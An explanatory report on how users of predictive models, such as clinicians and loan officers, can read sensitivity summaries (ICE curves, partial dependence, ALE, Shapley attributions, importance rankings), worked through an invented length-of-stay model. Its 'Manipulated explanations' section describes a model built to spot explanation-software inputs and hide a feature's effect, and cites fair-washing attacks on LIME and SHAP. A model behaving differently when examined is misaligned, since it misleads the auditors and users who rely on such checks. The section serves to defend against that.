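# Sensitivity information for model users: judging whether a deployed model still fits its domain

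## What is sensitivity information, and why would a model's user want it?

A predictive model takes in facts about a case and estimates something nobody knows yet, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital or whether a borrower will repay. Sensitivity information is any account of how that estimate changes when the facts change. It can be a single number (an emergency admission adds a day and a half to the predicted stay), a curve, a table, or a slider that a person moves while watching the prediction. Developers use it to check their own work. This report is about its value to model users, people such as clinicians and loan officers who rely on a model's output in their work but did not build the model.

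Many people use models they didn't build. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 69% used predictive AI. Of those, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, 68% had models from another vendor and 55% had some of their own. Even when a hospital builds its own model, the doctors and nurses who use it usually didn't help build it.

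### User, developer and validator

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, distinguishes the people who develop a bank's model from those who validate it and those who use it. The developer chooses the inputs, assumptions and method. The validator, who needs technical skill and enough independence to challenge the developer, tests whether the model performs as expected and looks for its limits. The user works with the output, knows the business, and may question the method when a result looks odd. When a bank buys its model, the vendor may withhold the code, data and methodology, so users and validators may have to assess the model without them.

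Hospitals have a similar arrangement. According to ONC, the US government's health information technology office, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI checked at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 71% checked all or most of them. Hospitals most often held a dedicated committee (66%) or department heads (60%) accountable. But clinicians who use the models are generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

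Users bring knowledge of the domain to that task. A model can learn a meaningless relation between input and output and still score well, which is why *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), an interview study of industry practice, treats domain experts as necessary for interpreting results. Users' aims also differ from a developer's. *RuleMatrix* (2018) presents a tool that displays a model's behaviour as rules, built for experts who want to know how a model behaves so that they can work with it, and who need to know when and where it is likely to fail.

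### A model of length of stay

An invented hospital model will serve as the example throughout. It predicts how many days a patient will stay:

predicted stay = 2 + 0.05 × (age − 50) + 1.5 × emergency + 0.02 × (age − 50) × emergency

The model has two features, or named inputs. The first is age in years. The second, emergency, is 1 for a patient who arrives as an emergency and 0 for an elective patient, whose admission was planned. The output is the number of days. For an elective patient aged 70, the model predicts 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.0 days. For an emergency patient of the same age, it adds 1.5 days and a further 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 days, for a total of 4.9 days.

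| Age | Elective (days) | Emergency (days) | Added by emergency admission (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 75 | 3.25 | 5.25 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column is sensitivity information, as is the observation that each extra year of age adds 0.05 days for an elective patient and 0.07 for an emergency patient. The two features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

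Real models can be nearly as small. *Length of postoperative stay prediction in elderly patients with hip fractures* (2026) describes one with three inputs. Age and a score for other illnesses have the most influence, and the type of surgery acts through its interactions with them. Because the model is a neural network, a surgeon cannot work out its behaviour from a short formula, and somebody has to compute it. Other models are much larger. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) reports on a child-welfare screening model with more than 400 features, where most of the users' confusion came from the features themselves, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". A user who cannot tell what a feature means cannot judge whether its effect is reasonable, even if the effect has been calculated well.

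### Other uses of the word

Accuracy figures compare a model's predictions with what happened afterwards, whereas sensitivity information requires only the model and some inputs. Many formulas besides the one above could have an average error of one day on the hospital's patients, including some that ignore emergency admission. Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022), in *Are Metrics Enough?*, interviewed seven data scientists and six subject matter experts at a large pharmaceutical company and concluded that accuracy and error metrics alone were not enough for experts who had to make decisions with a model. Sensitivity information cannot replace those metrics either, because a formula can be clear and still give wrong predictions for every patient.

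Clinicians are likely to think first of an older medical meaning of "sensitivity", the true-positive rate, which is the share of people with a condition whom a test or model correctly flags. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) uses this meaning when it lists sensitivity, beside specificity, among the metrics clinicians should be able to interpret. This rate does not measure how much a model's output depends on a given input. If a model has a true-positive rate of 95%, its output may depend strongly or hardly at all on a patient's age.

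"Sensitive" can also describe personal attributes that call for special care. Both senses occur in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), whose tool can be used to measure the impact of "sensitive features, such as gender or race". The hospital model is sensitive to emergency admission, but few people would call emergency admission a sensitive attribute.

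### Judging a model before the outcomes arrive

Suppose a ward manager learns that, for patients between 50 and 75, the model adds 1.5 to 2 days to its predicted stay for an emergency admission. The manager also knows that the hospital has just opened a unit that sends most emergency patients home the next morning, and so can tell at once that the model's figure is out of date. An accuracy report would also show this, but only after enough patients had gone home and somebody had compared their stays with the predictions. The central idea behind giving users sensitivity information is that it turns part of the model into a claim about their own domain, which they may be able to check from what they already know.

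For length of stay the delay is short, because every patient's outcome is known at discharge, but in other applications it can be long. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a fraud confirmed only after a dispute is resolved and a loan that defaults months after the decision. It also covers outcomes that are missing because of the model's decisions, as when a bank refuses an applicant and so does not find out whether that person would have repaid. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, found that in many production environments reliable outcomes are late, costly or unavailable.

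The world keeps changing after a model is built. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that researchers have documented falling accuracy after development across clinical fields, in both simple regressions and advanced machine learning. Input drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs a model receives after deployment, as when a ward starts to take older patients. Concept drift is a change in the true relation between inputs and outcome, as when emergency patients begin to go home sooner. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies of model monitoring, point out that input drift may be harmless, while concept drift usually damages performance and is hard to detect. Diagnosing either takes more than a feature effect, but a user's knowledge of the domain looks most valuable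 for concept drift, because people who work in the domain may notice the relation changing before it shows in the data.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-alerting model because it was raising spurious alarms. Finlayson and colleagues explain that covid-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. They advise clinicians to note when a model's predictions disagree with their own judgment, but their letter does not report that anyone had shown the hospital's clinicians how much a fever raised the score. This is conjecture, but a clinician who knew that might have asked whether the model still fit its patients as soon as the wards filled with people whose fevers came from a virus.

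A user can also test an expectation about how the model behaves. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) presents a tool that lets users alter a recorded heartbeat and see how the classification changes. In one example, the model has labelled a narrow beat as supraventricular ectopic, a type of early beat for which narrowness is one indicator. A user who suspects that the model is relying on the narrowness would expect stretching the beat to move the classification towards normal, and it did. This check requires no new patients or outcome data, but the user must know what a narrow beat should indicate.

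All this assumes that the user's picture of the relation in question is correct and current. A manager who remembers one bad winter may reject a good model. The user also has to compare like with like. The model's figure of 1.9 days is the gap between its predictions for an emergency and an elective patient who are both 70. If the ward's emergency patients are typically 75 and its elective patients 60, the model predicts 5.25 days for a typical emergency patient and 2.5 for a typical elective one, a gap of 2.75. A manager who takes 2.75 days as "the difference emergencies make" would wrongly conclude that the model's figure is too low.

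### Fit for purpose

Whether a wrong figure matters depends on what the model is for. A model's intended use is the decision, population and setting its developers built it for. A model is fit for purpose if it is good enough for a stated use, setting and time. The hospital model might be fit for estimating how many beds a ward will need next week, because errors on individual patients partly cancel out, but unfit for telling a family which day to pick up a patient.

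The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that a model's match with what it represents is only part of what makes it adequate. The model has to suit a target, a user, a method of use, the background circumstances and a goal, all taken together. One of Parker's examples is a mathematical model whose equations are very accurate but so complex that its users can't understand the explanation it was meant to supply. The model is inadequate for them, and more accuracy would not help. The Federal Reserve makes the related point that a bank's model can be sound and produce accurate outputs but still carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

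Parker also describes evaluators who did much what the ward manager does. A team led by Haasnoot had a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century, and could not wait for the outcomes. Instead, they changed parts of the model, such as the features of dikes, and checked whether experts and stakeholders found the resulting reductions in flood damage plausible. Parker classes this as an indirect test. Plausible responses count in a model's favour but don't settle whether it is fit, and the team also compared the model's results with past observations and with more complex models. Parker remarks that evaluators often don't spell out how they combine such findings into a verdict.

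Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that separating those who generate data from those who use them can keep fitness for purpose from being a good evaluation tool. Wallis is writing about data, but a hospital ward that buys its model from a vendor is separated from the model's makers in much the same way. Sensitivity information partly makes up for that separation. The ward can't learn from it what purpose the makers had in mind, so a statement of intended use has to come with it.

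### Origins in sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis, the practice of changing a model's inputs to see how its output changes, is much older than the current interest in explaining AI. It grew out of the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, as computing power became available. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) lists environmental modelling, engineering, nuclear safety and economics among the fields that use it, and notes that the European Union officially requires it for policy assessment.

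Sensitivity analysis traditionally addresses a narrower question than the user's. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, define it as the study of how uncertainty in a model's output can be divided among the uncertain inputs. They distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. (Economists often call uncertainty analysis "sensitivity analysis", so a loan officer may meet the term in that sense.) The paper also describes a use close to the ward manager's. If the output depends strongly on an input that the analyst thought irrelevant, either the analyst has learned something unexpected about the system or the model contains an error. A surprised user faces the same two possibilities and can't tell from the surprise alone which is true.

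The field also distinguishes local from global methods. A local method measures sensitivity at one point. Its simplest form is a derivative, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. For an elective patient in the hospital model, the derivative with respect to age is 0.05 days per year. A global method varies all the inputs over their ranges. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) describes the usual procedure as drawing inputs at random, running the model on them, and giving each input a number for its contribution to the variability of the output. The hospital model shows why a user might want both kinds of method. It predicts a stay of 2 days for an elective patient of 50. Raising the age to 70 adds 1.0 day, and changing the admission to an emergency adds 1.5. Making both changes adds 2.9 days, which is 0.4 more than the sum, and changing one feature at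 a time from that starting point would not reveal the difference. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, changing one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

Machine learning developed largely apart from this tradition. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that its methods for interpreting models are a form of sensitivity analysis under other names. One of their examples is partial dependence, the average prediction over a dataset when one feature is set to a chosen value in every row. They trace the approach behind it to a mathematical decomposition published in 1948. Their position paper is about how to classify these methods, not whether they help anyone. The classification is still useful because it groups a regression coefficient, a curve and a what-if slider together as ways to show how a model's output changes with its inputs.

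Analysts can often query a physical model over its whole input space. A trained model, however, is fitted to data in which features are correlated, so its predictions for combinations that are rare in the data may not reflect anything real. Changing a feature can also change the prediction without changing the outcome. For example, relabelling an emergency admission as elective would cut a 70-year-old's predicted stay by 1.9 days, but the patient would not go home any sooner.

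For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Data scientists at financial institutions wanted to make small changes to a model's inputs and watch the output, since an unexpectedly large jump can be a sign of an unstable model. Some organisations had explanations of individual predictions, but mostly engineers and data scientists used them, to audit models before release. Few of the explanations reached the people who worked with the output.

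## Which summaries show how a model's output varies with its inputs?

A summary of a model's behavior may be a slider, a curve, a bar chart or a ranked list. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes feature effects from feature importance. A feature effect is the direction and size of the change in the prediction as a feature changes. Importance measures how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy or to the variation in its predictions. Users who want to compare a model with their knowledge of the domain mostly need effects, but software often supplies importance.

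The length-of-stay model is small enough that every summary can be worked out by hand. The calculations below assume that the hospital's patients have a mean age of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, 40% of them are emergencies, and age and emergency are independent. The mean prediction is then 2 + 0.05 × 10 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 3.18 days.

### Changing one input for one case

The simplest summary is the difference between two predictions. Writing f for the model:

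change = f(new value, other features) − f(old value, other features)

For a 70-year-old emergency patient, the model predicts 4.9 days. If the user changes the age to 75, the prediction rises by 0.35 to 5.25 days. The user sees exactly what the model would have predicted for a slightly different patient, without averaging or a dataset.

The result holds only for that patient and that change. The same five-year increase adds 0.25 days for an elective patient. If the model had a jump at age 80, changing the age from 70 to 75 would not show it. The model also returns a prediction for any number the user types. It predicts 9.1 days for an emergency patient aged 130, without a warning.

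An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve repeats the change across the whole range of a feature. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced these curves and drew one for every case in the data:

ICE curve of case i at value v = f(v, other features of case i)

In the hospital model, every elective patient has the same line, rising 0.05 days per year of age, and every emergency patient has a steeper one, rising 0.07. Real models produce many overlapping curves at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also suggest subtracting each curve's value at a common starting point. If the hospital's curves all start from zero at age 50, they reach 1.5 days for elective patients and 2.1 for emergencies by age 80. Without an interaction, all the curves would have the same shape, so curves that spread apart in this way show that the feature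 interacts with something else.

Only one point on each curve belongs to a real case. The rest are predictions for hypothetical cases, and marking the real point shows how far each curve extends beyond it. In a model of white wine quality, Goldstein and colleagues found that the predicted score of low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose and then began to climb. The rising part of the curves had no marked points, and the researchers concluded that the model had probably carried over a trend from higher-alcohol wines.

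ICE curves are harder to use with large datasets. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, points out that thousands of curves on one plot cover each other, which may hide the unusual ones.

### Partial dependence, and what an average hides

A partial dependence plot averages the ICE curves into a single line. For each age, the software sets every patient to that age, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the predictions.

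partial dependence at v = (1/n) × sum over all n cases of f(v, other features of case i)

At age 50, the hospital's figure is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.6 days. At 70, it is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.9 = 3.76 days. The figure rises by 1.16 days over 20 years, a slope of 0.058 days a year. For admission type, partial dependence gives 2.5 days for elective and 4.2 days for emergency, a difference of 1.7 days.

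This line suits a user who wants to know how predictions change with age across all patients. However, no individual patient has a slope of 0.058, which is an average of 0.05 and 0.07 weighted by the number of patients in each group. If emergencies rose to 70% of admissions, the slope would become 0.064 without any change to the model.

Here the two slopes are close, so averaging them loses little. But if the model's predicted stay fell by 0.075 days per year of age for emergency patients, the partial dependence slope would be 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.075 = 0. A user who saw that flat line would conclude that the model ignored age, even though it relied on age for every patient.

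Goldstein and colleagues found something similar when they fitted a flexible model to data from 156 patients in a clinical trial of depression treatments who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Partial dependence on treatment was flat, but the individual curves crossed. Switching treatment changed a patient's predicted score by between −3 and +3 points on a standard depression scale, a range they describe as highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

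An interaction in a fitted model may be noise, especially in a dataset of 156 patients. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which treatment did not interact with anything, refitted the model to each, and placed the plot from the real data among the 19 simulated ones. They could pick out the real plot, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

The usual remedy is to draw the ICE curves behind the average, or to average within groups. Britton's tool automates the second option by clustering curves of similar shape and describing each cluster with a short rule. For a bicycle-hire model, a user might read that temperature raises predicted demand at weekends but matters less on weekdays. In the hospital model, separate lines for elective and emergency patients would recover the slopes of 0.05 and 0.07 exactly.

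A single partial dependence curve also doesn't show its own uncertainty, so a user can't tell from it whether a bend reflects a real effect or chance variation in the sample. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which one feature had no effect on the outcome, then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 100 cases. A single curve could still suggest that the feature had an effect. Recomputing the curve on other samples, and on forests fitted to fresh data, showed how much it varied.

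### Correlated features and impossible cases

Setting every patient's age to 50 is harmless when the other features are unrelated to age. But suppose the hospital adds a third feature, years since retirement. For an 85-year-old who retired 20 years ago, the software would change only the age, and the model would predict the stay of a 50-year-old who retired 20 years ago. That prediction would have the same weight in the average as any other.

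When features are correlated, partial dependence requires predictions for combinations of values that the model has seen rarely or never in training. In Britton's example, computing partial dependence on height from a dataset of health records requires predictions for children six feet tall. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of a young worker with many years in the job.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that partial dependence can be very inaccurate when features are strongly correlated. Apley generated 200 cases with two nearly equal features and an outcome equal to the first feature plus the square of the second, then fitted a decision tree. At low values of the first feature, partial dependence was far too high because it included the tree's predictions for cases where the first feature was low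 and the second high. The data contained no such cases, and the tree greatly overestimated their outcomes. When he fitted a neural network to each of 50 new datasets, the partial dependence curves were often so inaccurate that he judged them of little use.

The size of the distortion depends on the model. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which two features had a correlation of 0.9 and compared estimated curves with the true ones. The mean squared error of partial dependence for the first feature was 0.28 for a well-tuned boosted-tree model trained on 1,250 cases and 0.005 for a well-tuned model built from smooth curves. The smooth model's form suited the true function, so it could extend sensibly into regions with no data.

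One possible remedy, which Apley calls a marginal plot, is to average only over real cases with roughly the chosen value, but this mixes up the effects of correlated features. The earlier gap of 2.75 days between the ward's typical emergency and elective patients mixes the effects of admission type and age, because the emergency patients were also older.

#### Accumulated local effects

Apley's own solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) sets out the procedure in steps. First, the software divides the feature's range into many intervals, say 60 to 62, 62 to 64 and so on. For each patient in an interval, it computes the prediction at the upper edge minus the prediction at the lower edge, with the patient's other features unchanged. It averages these differences within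 the interval. Finally, it adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest:

ALE at v = sum over intervals k up to v of [average, over the cases in interval k, of f(upper edge, other features) − f(lower edge, other features)] − a constant

The constant centres the curve so that its average over the data is zero. A 61-year-old patient's age is varied only between 60 and 62, so the model is hardly ever evaluated on an impossible case. Each difference is between two predictions for the same patient, so the other features' contributions cancel out.

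For the hospital's patients, each small step in age adds 0.05 days to the predicted stay for the 60% who are elective and 0.07 for the 40% who are emergencies. ALE and partial dependence both have the average of these, 0.058, as their slope. At age 70 the centred ALE value is 0.58, so age puts a 70-year-old patient's predicted stay 0.58 days above the average.

Partial dependence and ALE differ in accuracy on correlated data. In the simulation by Heiß and colleagues, partial dependence had an error of 0.28 for the boosted-tree model, while ALE had an error of 0.016. ALE also takes less computation. Apley calculates that with 50 grid points, partial dependence needs 25 times as many model runs as ALE.

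A drawback of ALE is that it averages over a different group of people in each interval. Suppose emergencies made up 20% of admissions at age 50 and 60% at age 80. The ALE slope would be 0.054 at 50 and 0.062 at 80, so the curve would bend upwards even though every patient's own line is straight. A user might wrongly conclude from the bend that, in the model, ageing speeds up after some point. Apley gives a more extreme example, a model that multiplies two correlated features. Partial dependence on either feature is flat, while ALE is a parabola. He doubts that either curve is more meaningful, since nobody should interpret the effect of one feature alone when the interaction is this strong.

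ALE also needs more data, because each interval must contain enough cases. When Heiß and colleagues trained the boosted trees on 1,000 cases and computed the curves on the remaining 250, ALE's error was nearly three times as large as when they used all 1,250 for both purposes, while partial dependence's error rose by about 7%. They advise computing these curves on the training data or by cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results.

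Researchers disagree about whether the impossible cases are a fault. Molnar and colleagues note that partial dependence is in a sense "true to the model", because it shows what the model would output for such cases, which someone testing the model's limits may want to know. Scholbeck and colleagues accept that argument up to a point, but question the value of an explanation that does not reflect anything in the world. The second view seems more useful for a ward manager, who can compare the model with experience only for patients who could actually arrive on the ward.

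### Dividing one prediction among its features

Attributions divide a single prediction among the model's features. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

For the emergency patient of 70, the difference is 4.9 − 3.18 = 1.72 days. To divide it, the software needs a prediction for a patient about whom it knows only some of the features. A common choice is to average over the values that the missing features take in the data. That gives four figures:

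| What is known about the patient | Prediction (days) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.18 |
| Age is 70 | 3.76 |
| Admission is an emergency | 4.20 |
| Both | 4.90 |

If age is revealed first, it adds 3.76 − 3.18 = 0.58 days. If it is revealed second, it adds 4.90 − 4.20 = 0.70. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.64 days. Emergency adds 1.02 or 1.14, depending on the order, with an average of 1.08. Together they make up the 1.72 days. With more features the same averaging runs over every possible order. If v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and d is the number of features, the share of feature j is:

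φ(j) = sum over sets S without j of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The result shows how much each feature raised this patient's prediction above the average, but not how the prediction would change if a feature changed. An emergency patient aged exactly 60 has an attribution of zero for age because 60 is the average age, yet each additional year would still add 0.07 days to the predicted stay. A user would therefore be wrong to read the zero as meaning that age doesn't affect this patient's prediction.

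The bar chart also doesn't show interactions separately. When both age and emergency are known, the prediction is 0.12 days higher than it would be if their separate effects simply added. The Shapley calculation gives half of that difference to each feature, so the 0.64 shown for age consists of 0.58 for age alone and 0.06 for its interaction with emergency.

The attributions also depend on the comparison patient, and changing it can reverse the order of importance for the same model and the same patient. If the software compares the patient with a 50-year-old elective patient, it attributes 1.2 days to age and 1.7 to emergency status. If it uses a 50-year-old emergency patient instead, it attributes the whole 1.4-day difference to age and nothing to emergency status.

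When features are correlated, it also matters how the software fills in a missing one. It can draw the value from the whole dataset, which creates impossible cases, or only from cases that resemble the patient in the known features. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, analyze the second method for a model that uses one feature and ignores another that is correlated with it. With a correlation of 0.9, their formulas assign the ignored feature about half the importance of the one in use, so a user could wrongly conclude that the model uses both.

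### What importance rankings leave out

A ranked list of features is perhaps the most familiar summary, but it is one of the least informative for this purpose. Permutation importance and Sobol variance shares are two common ways to produce one.

Permutation importance measures how much worse the model does when one column of the data is scrambled:

importance of feature j = error after shuffling column j − error before shuffling

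Suppose the hospital model is right on average for every kind of patient, and the error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual stay. Shuffling the ages gives each patient another patient's age. The squared age difference between two random patients averages 200, and the average squared slope is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.07² = 0.00346, so the error rises by 200 × 0.00346 = 0.69. Shuffling the admission types raises it by 1.41, so admission type is about twice as important as age by this measure.

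Permutation importance requires actual outcomes, so users can't calculate it until those are known. It can also miss features that a model relies on. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features of pure noise. The model fitted chance patterns, so its predictions depended on the features, as Shapley values showed. But permutation importance on new data was near zero for every feature, because none helped the model to predict. In a case like this, a user who wants to know whether a model relies on a postcode would get false reassurance from permutation importance.

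Sobol shares use only the predictions. They divide the variance of the output among the inputs:

first-order share of feature j = variance of (average prediction at each value of j) / variance of all predictions

Partial dependence on age has a slope of 0.058, so age contributes 0.058² × 100 = 0.336 to the variance. Emergency contributes 1.7² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.694, and the interaction contributes 0.02² × 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0096. Of the total of 1.04, age accounts for about 32% and emergency for 67%, which are their first-order shares, and the interaction accounts for 1%. A feature's total share also includes its interactions, so it is 33% for age and 68% for emergency. A large gap between a feature's first-order and total shares shows that it interacts with other features, but not which ones.

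Models that behave very differently can have the same percentages. A model that reversed the age effect, treating a patient of 80 as the original treats one of 40, would also have shares of 32%, 67% and 1%. It would predict shorter stays for older people, a mistake any nurse would see at once from a curve of predicted stay against age. In another model, age might make no difference except for a jump of 1.16 days at 60. If half the patients are above that age, the variance due to age is 0.336, the same as in the original. The ranking would not show this threshold, though it might matter a great deal to a patient aged 59.

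Correlation between features also distorts these measures. Zhu and Apley show that in a simple linear model, a feature's total Sobol effect shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ², where ρ is its correlation with another feature. At a correlation of 0.9, each of the pair keeps only 19% of the importance it would otherwise have, so a much weaker uncorrelated feature can rank above both. Measures that shuffle a column have a different problem, because shuffling creates impossible combinations of inputs. Zhu and Apley propose a measure built from the small local changes used in ALE. In their tests, it agreed with the usual rankings when correlation was mild and was more reliable when correlation was strong. It still only ranks features and doesn't show the direction or shape of their effects.

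*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* shows that a ranking of features can differ substantially from explanations of individual predictions. Its example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. For two passengers, the explanations of the individual predictions gave most weight to sex and passenger class. The Sobol ranking for the same model put class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard at the top, and sex among the features with less effect, possibly because the software had split sex into two columns, one for male and one for female. A method that varies columns independently would then produce passengers marked as both male and female, or as neither.

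### Models whose curves are the model itself

All the summaries so far treat the model as something to probe from outside. A generalized additive model needs no probing, because it is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

f(x) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + chosen pairs such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Each curve is called a shape function. The model predicts by adding one value from each curve, so a plot of the curves describes the model completely, and a user can find every threshold and change of direction in it. The hospital model is of this kind, with a straight line for age, a step for emergency and one paired term. Molnar and colleagues point out that averaging cannot conceal an interaction in such a model, because the developer decides in advance which pairs to include.

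The plots still need some care. The hospital formula shows 1.5 days for emergency because it measures age from 50. Somebody could rewrite it to measure age from 60:

predicted stay = 2.5 + 0.05 × (age − 60) + 1.7 × emergency + 0.02 × (age − 60) × emergency

The predictions are unchanged, but the effect of emergency now appears as 1.7. Both figures are correct, but a user who sees the emergency curve without the paired term, or without the age it refers to, can't tell which patients it describes. A shape function also continues smoothly through ages at which the hospital has no patients.

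Whether a hospital or bank can use such a model depends on how much less accurate it would be. Molnar and colleagues cite comparisons in credit scoring, heart disease and fetal growth in which simple models did about as well as complex ones. They advise starting with a simple model and moving to a complex one only if the gain matters. Users who buy a finished model can't make that choice. Even an additive model is hard to read when it has hundreds of curves.

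### Disagreement between attribution methods

Users of complex models usually depend on one of several attribution methods. The SHAP software estimates Shapley values, which are each input's share of a prediction. It has a general version (KernelSHAP) and a faster one for tree-based models (TreeSHAP). LIME, another popular method, makes many small random changes to a case, records the predictions, fits a simple linear model to them and reports that model's slopes.

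Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of them expected the numbers to differ, but they counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave a feature opposite signs. One data scientist described a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

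Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and confirmed that the methods often disagree. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. A loan officer is unlikely to do better than these specialists.

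More recent papers also report disagreements, though of different kinds. For a credit-risk model, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top features but ranked them quite differently. LIME's first feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, reports that their attributions differ in direction as well as size. It suggests that these differences may arise where the model is strongly curved, where features interact or where data are thin. If so, disagreement is somewhat useful as a warning about those regions.

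Much of the disagreement between methods follows from their definitions. In the hospital example, the same patient's age received attributions of 0.64, 1.2 and 1.4 days, all calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what the case is compared with. They argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, and propose a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution. The checklist is sensible for a research paper, but a clinician would still need somebody to turn the answers into a plain statement such as "compared with the average patient on this ward".

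Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models differed on at least one of their top three SHAP features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. The explanation method may be working correctly in these cases, since two models can use different features to reach the same prediction.

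*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when some features are nearly duplicates. For example, if a hospital records both age and year of birth, one model may use age and another year of birth, yet both will make the same predictions. A faithful ranking puts a different feature first for each model, so it is not stable across equivalent models. Leaving the two features tied avoids this but makes the ranking incomplete. Users can therefore treat closely related features as a group and not worry about which comes first.

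Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this that lets the developer control the amount of disagreement. This would spare users some confusion, but it would also make agreement weaker evidence, because methods that agree by design are no longer independent checks on each other.

### Manipulated explanations

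A vendor could hide a feature's effect by making the model behave differently on impossible records. For example, the model with age and years since retirement could first check whether the two values fit together. If they do, the patient is probably real, and the model applies its true formula, in which age has a large effect. If they don't, the record probably comes from explanation software, and the model returns a prediction that ignores age. Real patients would always get the true formula, but a partial dependence curve for age built largely from impossible records would look almost flat.

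Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP can be attacked in practice and used for "fair washing", which means using an explanation to make a biased model look fair. Sarpong and Commey report that an attacker can produce almost any attribution while barely changing the prediction. They list this weakness with the ordinary ones because all of them come from the choices built into a method about absent features and comparison cases.

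Explanations can change even without an attacker. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of rounding a continuous feature into bins before passing it to an unchanged model. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but in some conditions up to 94% of the cases kept the same class and had large changes in their SHAP values. The rankings hardly changed. Anyone preparing an explanation could therefore make a feature's contribution look larger or smaller through a technical decision that few users would think to ask about.

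Accumulated local effects should be harder to manipulate with the retirement trick because they use inputs close to real cases, although a determined vendor might find other ways. A user's best protection is to change one input on a real, plausible case and look at the model's output, because a model altered to hide its behaviour there would also have to give the altered answer to real patients.

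### What a user can read from each summary

Each entry in the table is for a correctly computed summary, shown as the usual plot or number. Additions, such as marks for real cases, are noted where they make a difference.

| Summary | Direction | Size | Shape | Threshold | Interaction | Range supported by data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input changed for one case | Yes, for that case | Yes, for that change | No | Only if the change crosses it | Only by repeating it on other cases | No |
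| Individual conditional expectation curves | Yes, case by case | Yes, case by case | Yes | Yes | Yes, where curves differ in shape | Only if real values are marked |
| Partial dependence | On average | On average | On average | Yes, unless averaging blurs it | No | Only if the plot shows where the data lie |
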